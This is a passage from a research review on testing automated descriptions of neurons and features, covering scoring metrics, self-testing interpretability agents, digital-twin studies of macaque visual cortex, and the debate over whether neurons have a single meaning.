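Of the three measures, only overlap, which Xuanyuan and colleagues also use for graph networks, singles out "pet". Recall gives "animal" a perfect score too. Yet researchers measure recall in perhaps the most common test, in which they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether a description fits.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 scores for judging descriptions. They started from a correct description and either randomly removed half of the inputs it fits, which makes it too narrow, or added as many wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall both times. Only five reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they computed it as Bills and colleagues had, on a sample where half of the inputs were those that activated the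 neuron most. Computed that way, it fell only 60% of the time when the description was made too broad.

Scores for descriptions usually fail because most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, and a description fits all of those inputs and an equal number of others. The correlation between the description and the neuron's activity is about 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfect description, but balanced accuracy is only 0.0005 lower. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active inputs that fit the description and the share of inactive inputs that don't.

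WRAcc has the same weakness when few nodes support a rule, because dividing it by its maximum gives twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

Running the network on new inputs can also fail to show that a description is too narrow. If a researcher tests the description "dog" on the pet neuron by generating pictures of dogs, all of them activate the neuron and the description gets a perfect score, even though cats would activate it too. Oikarinen and colleagues find that tests on generated inputs generally favour descriptions that are too narrow, and advise against relying on such tests alone. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by also searching existing text for activations that the explanation missed. A good test of a description therefore needs both generated inputs and a large dataset.

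### Systems that test their own descriptions

Several recent systems let a language model run the whole cycle of guessing, testing and revising. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents one for image models. The system might guess, for instance, that an image model gives higher scores to pictures of suits in corporate settings. It then tests the image model on new pictures with and without such settings. If some pictures with corporate settings score low, or some without them score high, the system looks for a different explanation.

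*From Input to Output* (2026) applies a similar cycle to features in language models. Its system can put every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate the feature. This partly addresses the worry about narrow descriptions, because it includes tokens that nobody would have thought to try. A two-token template can't reveal a feature that needs a whole sentence of context, so the system can adjust the surrounding text too. It also changes the feature's value in texts that activate it and uses the effect on the output to revise the description of the feature.

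The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 24 test cases by default, including some meant to disprove its own hypothesis, and aims for 80% accuracy. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies larger components of a model. In each round it reads the previous results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It also decides when to stop, which is a weakness in any such system because it may stop as soon as its tests agree with a wrong hypothesis.

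*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images of the concept that a neuron supposedly detects and measures how often they activate it. This test favours narrow descriptions. The method then discards every description with a below-average activation rate and recomputes the average for the rest. The filter is sensible, but it raises the average whether or not the original descriptions were good.

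Researchers can also describe a feature by starting from its weights. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the weights to find tokens that ought to activate the feature, then run the model on those tokens and keep only the ones that do. They need this check because a strong connection in the weights doesn't always have an effect when the model runs. The descriptions suit features that respond to particular words regardless of context, and the researchers use a separate method for the rest.

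Other pipelines from 2026 still check their descriptions only on examples from a dataset. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model sort features into groups and name each group. To test a name, they give another language model ten texts from the dataset and ask it to find the five that activate a feature in the group. That model is right 83% of the time with the groups and names from the full pipeline, and 55% of the time with random groups.

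Some groups were tested by running the model. When Gemma-2 answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the pipeline usually finds a group for the state, here Texas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying the group made it more likely. So the group affects the answer, though "Texas" might still be too narrow or too broad a name for it.

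In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) also test feature labels separately from feature effects. They check the labels only on dataset samples, and test the effects by removing features from models that answer questions about images. Removing one of the top features for spatial relations lowered accuracy on the matching spatial questions by 10 to 15% on average, and hardly affected accuracy on general questions. This is good evidence that the features matter for spatial questions, but it doesn't confirm their labels, because a feature labelled "left of" could pass the same test if it detected any horizontal arrangement.

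### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, apply the same idea to living neurons, in two areas of the visual cortex of macaques. V1 is an early stage of vision, where neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges at a particular angle. V4 is a later stage with more complicated preferences. The design is unusually easy to follow:

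1. Describe. For each neuron, take the 15 images out of 1.2 million that excite it most and have Gemini 3.0 Pro write a detailed caption for each. Then have it summarise what the captions share. Do the same for the 15 images that suppress the neuron most, if it has enough background activity to suppress.
2. Generate. Have an image generator make new pictures from the summary, and rotate, resize and shift them to suit the neuron.
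3. Test. Compare the neuron's response to the best new picture with its responses to the original 1.2 million images.

The summary for one V4 neuron described a prominent, high-contrast feature like an eye. New pictures of glossy round forms with bright highlights excited it strongly. As a control, the researchers rotated, resized and shifted random images in the same way.

| Test | From descriptions | Random images |
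|---|---|---|
| V4, response in the top 5% | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, response in the bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response in the bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The method also recovered the known result that V1 neurons respond to edges and their angles, without being given that result. This is a useful check on the method.

However, the responses, including those to the 1.2 million original images, are predictions from a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response. No monkey saw the new pictures, so the experiment confirms only that the description fits the twin. Whether it also fits the neuron depends on how well the twin predicts responses to generated pictures, which may differ from the photographs it learned from.

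Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the recorded responses to unseen images. In V4, 52% of the recorded neurons qualified. The 96.1% in the table therefore amounts to about half of all the V4 neurons they recorded, and nobody knows whether the others are as easy to describe. They note that experiments on live animals have confirmed the predictions of similar twins, and they call such experiments an essential next step for their own work.

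Another worry is that the twin for V4, the captioner and the image generator all learned from similar collections of photographs, so they may all emphasise features of a picture that the neuron doesn't respond to. Lad and colleagues argue that shared biases can't explain the whole result, because random images pass through the same twin and do far worse. This is convincing up to a point, but the random images were photographs, while the others came from a generator that may tend to produce clean, centred shapes. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would be a fairer control.

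The target is also easy to reach. The top 5% of 1.2 million images is 60,000 images, so a picture can reach it and still excite the neuron much less than the 15 images the description was based on. And the test has the bias that Oikarinen and colleagues found. If the neuron responds to any dark, shiny ball, pictures of eyes will excite it, and "like an eye" will pass even though it is too narrow.

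Researchers who study artificial networks have the advantage of being able to test a description on the neuron itself, without a model that stands in for it. Huang and colleagues did this by running GPT-2 XL on new sentences.

### Whether a neuron has one meaning

These descriptions all assume that a neuron has a meaning simple enough to put in a sentence. For years, most researchers doubted this. The standard counterexample was a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders mainly to separate these concepts.

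In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this reading was mostly mistaken. Cammarata had helped write the 2023 explanations of GPT-2 XL and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay reexamines InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. According to a summary of the essay in inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

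Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis that neurons are "easy to interpret" and have "one main job". "Easy to interpret" is also a claim about reading neurons, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found random directions easy to read too. "One main job" allows for rare exceptions. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), lists a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. A handful of random texts will miss rare cases like that, as with the neuron for "2000". Tigges and colleagues do test descriptions in several ways, including by writing new inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that people want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in new situations, so the choice of dataset matters.

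Even if every neuron had one meaning, there would be many to interpret. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 8% of the relevant neurons at each token in one model, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 models, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

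Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, offer a way to reconcile the older evidence with the new claims. They examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is John the Ripper). An automatic description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

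In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding covers only what a neuron does at a single moment, so a neuron could still have more than one meaning if it serves different purposes in different texts.

Shone and Dunlap also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits Huang and colleagues' failure to change an answer by changing one neuron, and it suggests that a description of a neuron can be true even if the neuron has little influence on its own.

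An imperfect description of this kind can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Asking a model about itself

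Researchers can also ask a language model to describe its own activations. For example, they can insert a hidden vector into a prompt, ask the model what the vector means, and use the reply as the description. This is quick and doesn't require collecting top activations.

The reply is still text that the model generates, and a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) found, according to the summary on RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, with a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them. A model's answer about a feature outside that set could be a guess, and it might sound just as confident as an answer about a feature inside it.

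Researchers can test these answers like any other description. If the answer is that a neuron represents years, they can compare the neuron's activations on sentences with and without years, and search other text for activations that the answer doesn't cover. They can also swap the neuron's value between the prompts "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is" and see whether the model's next word changes.
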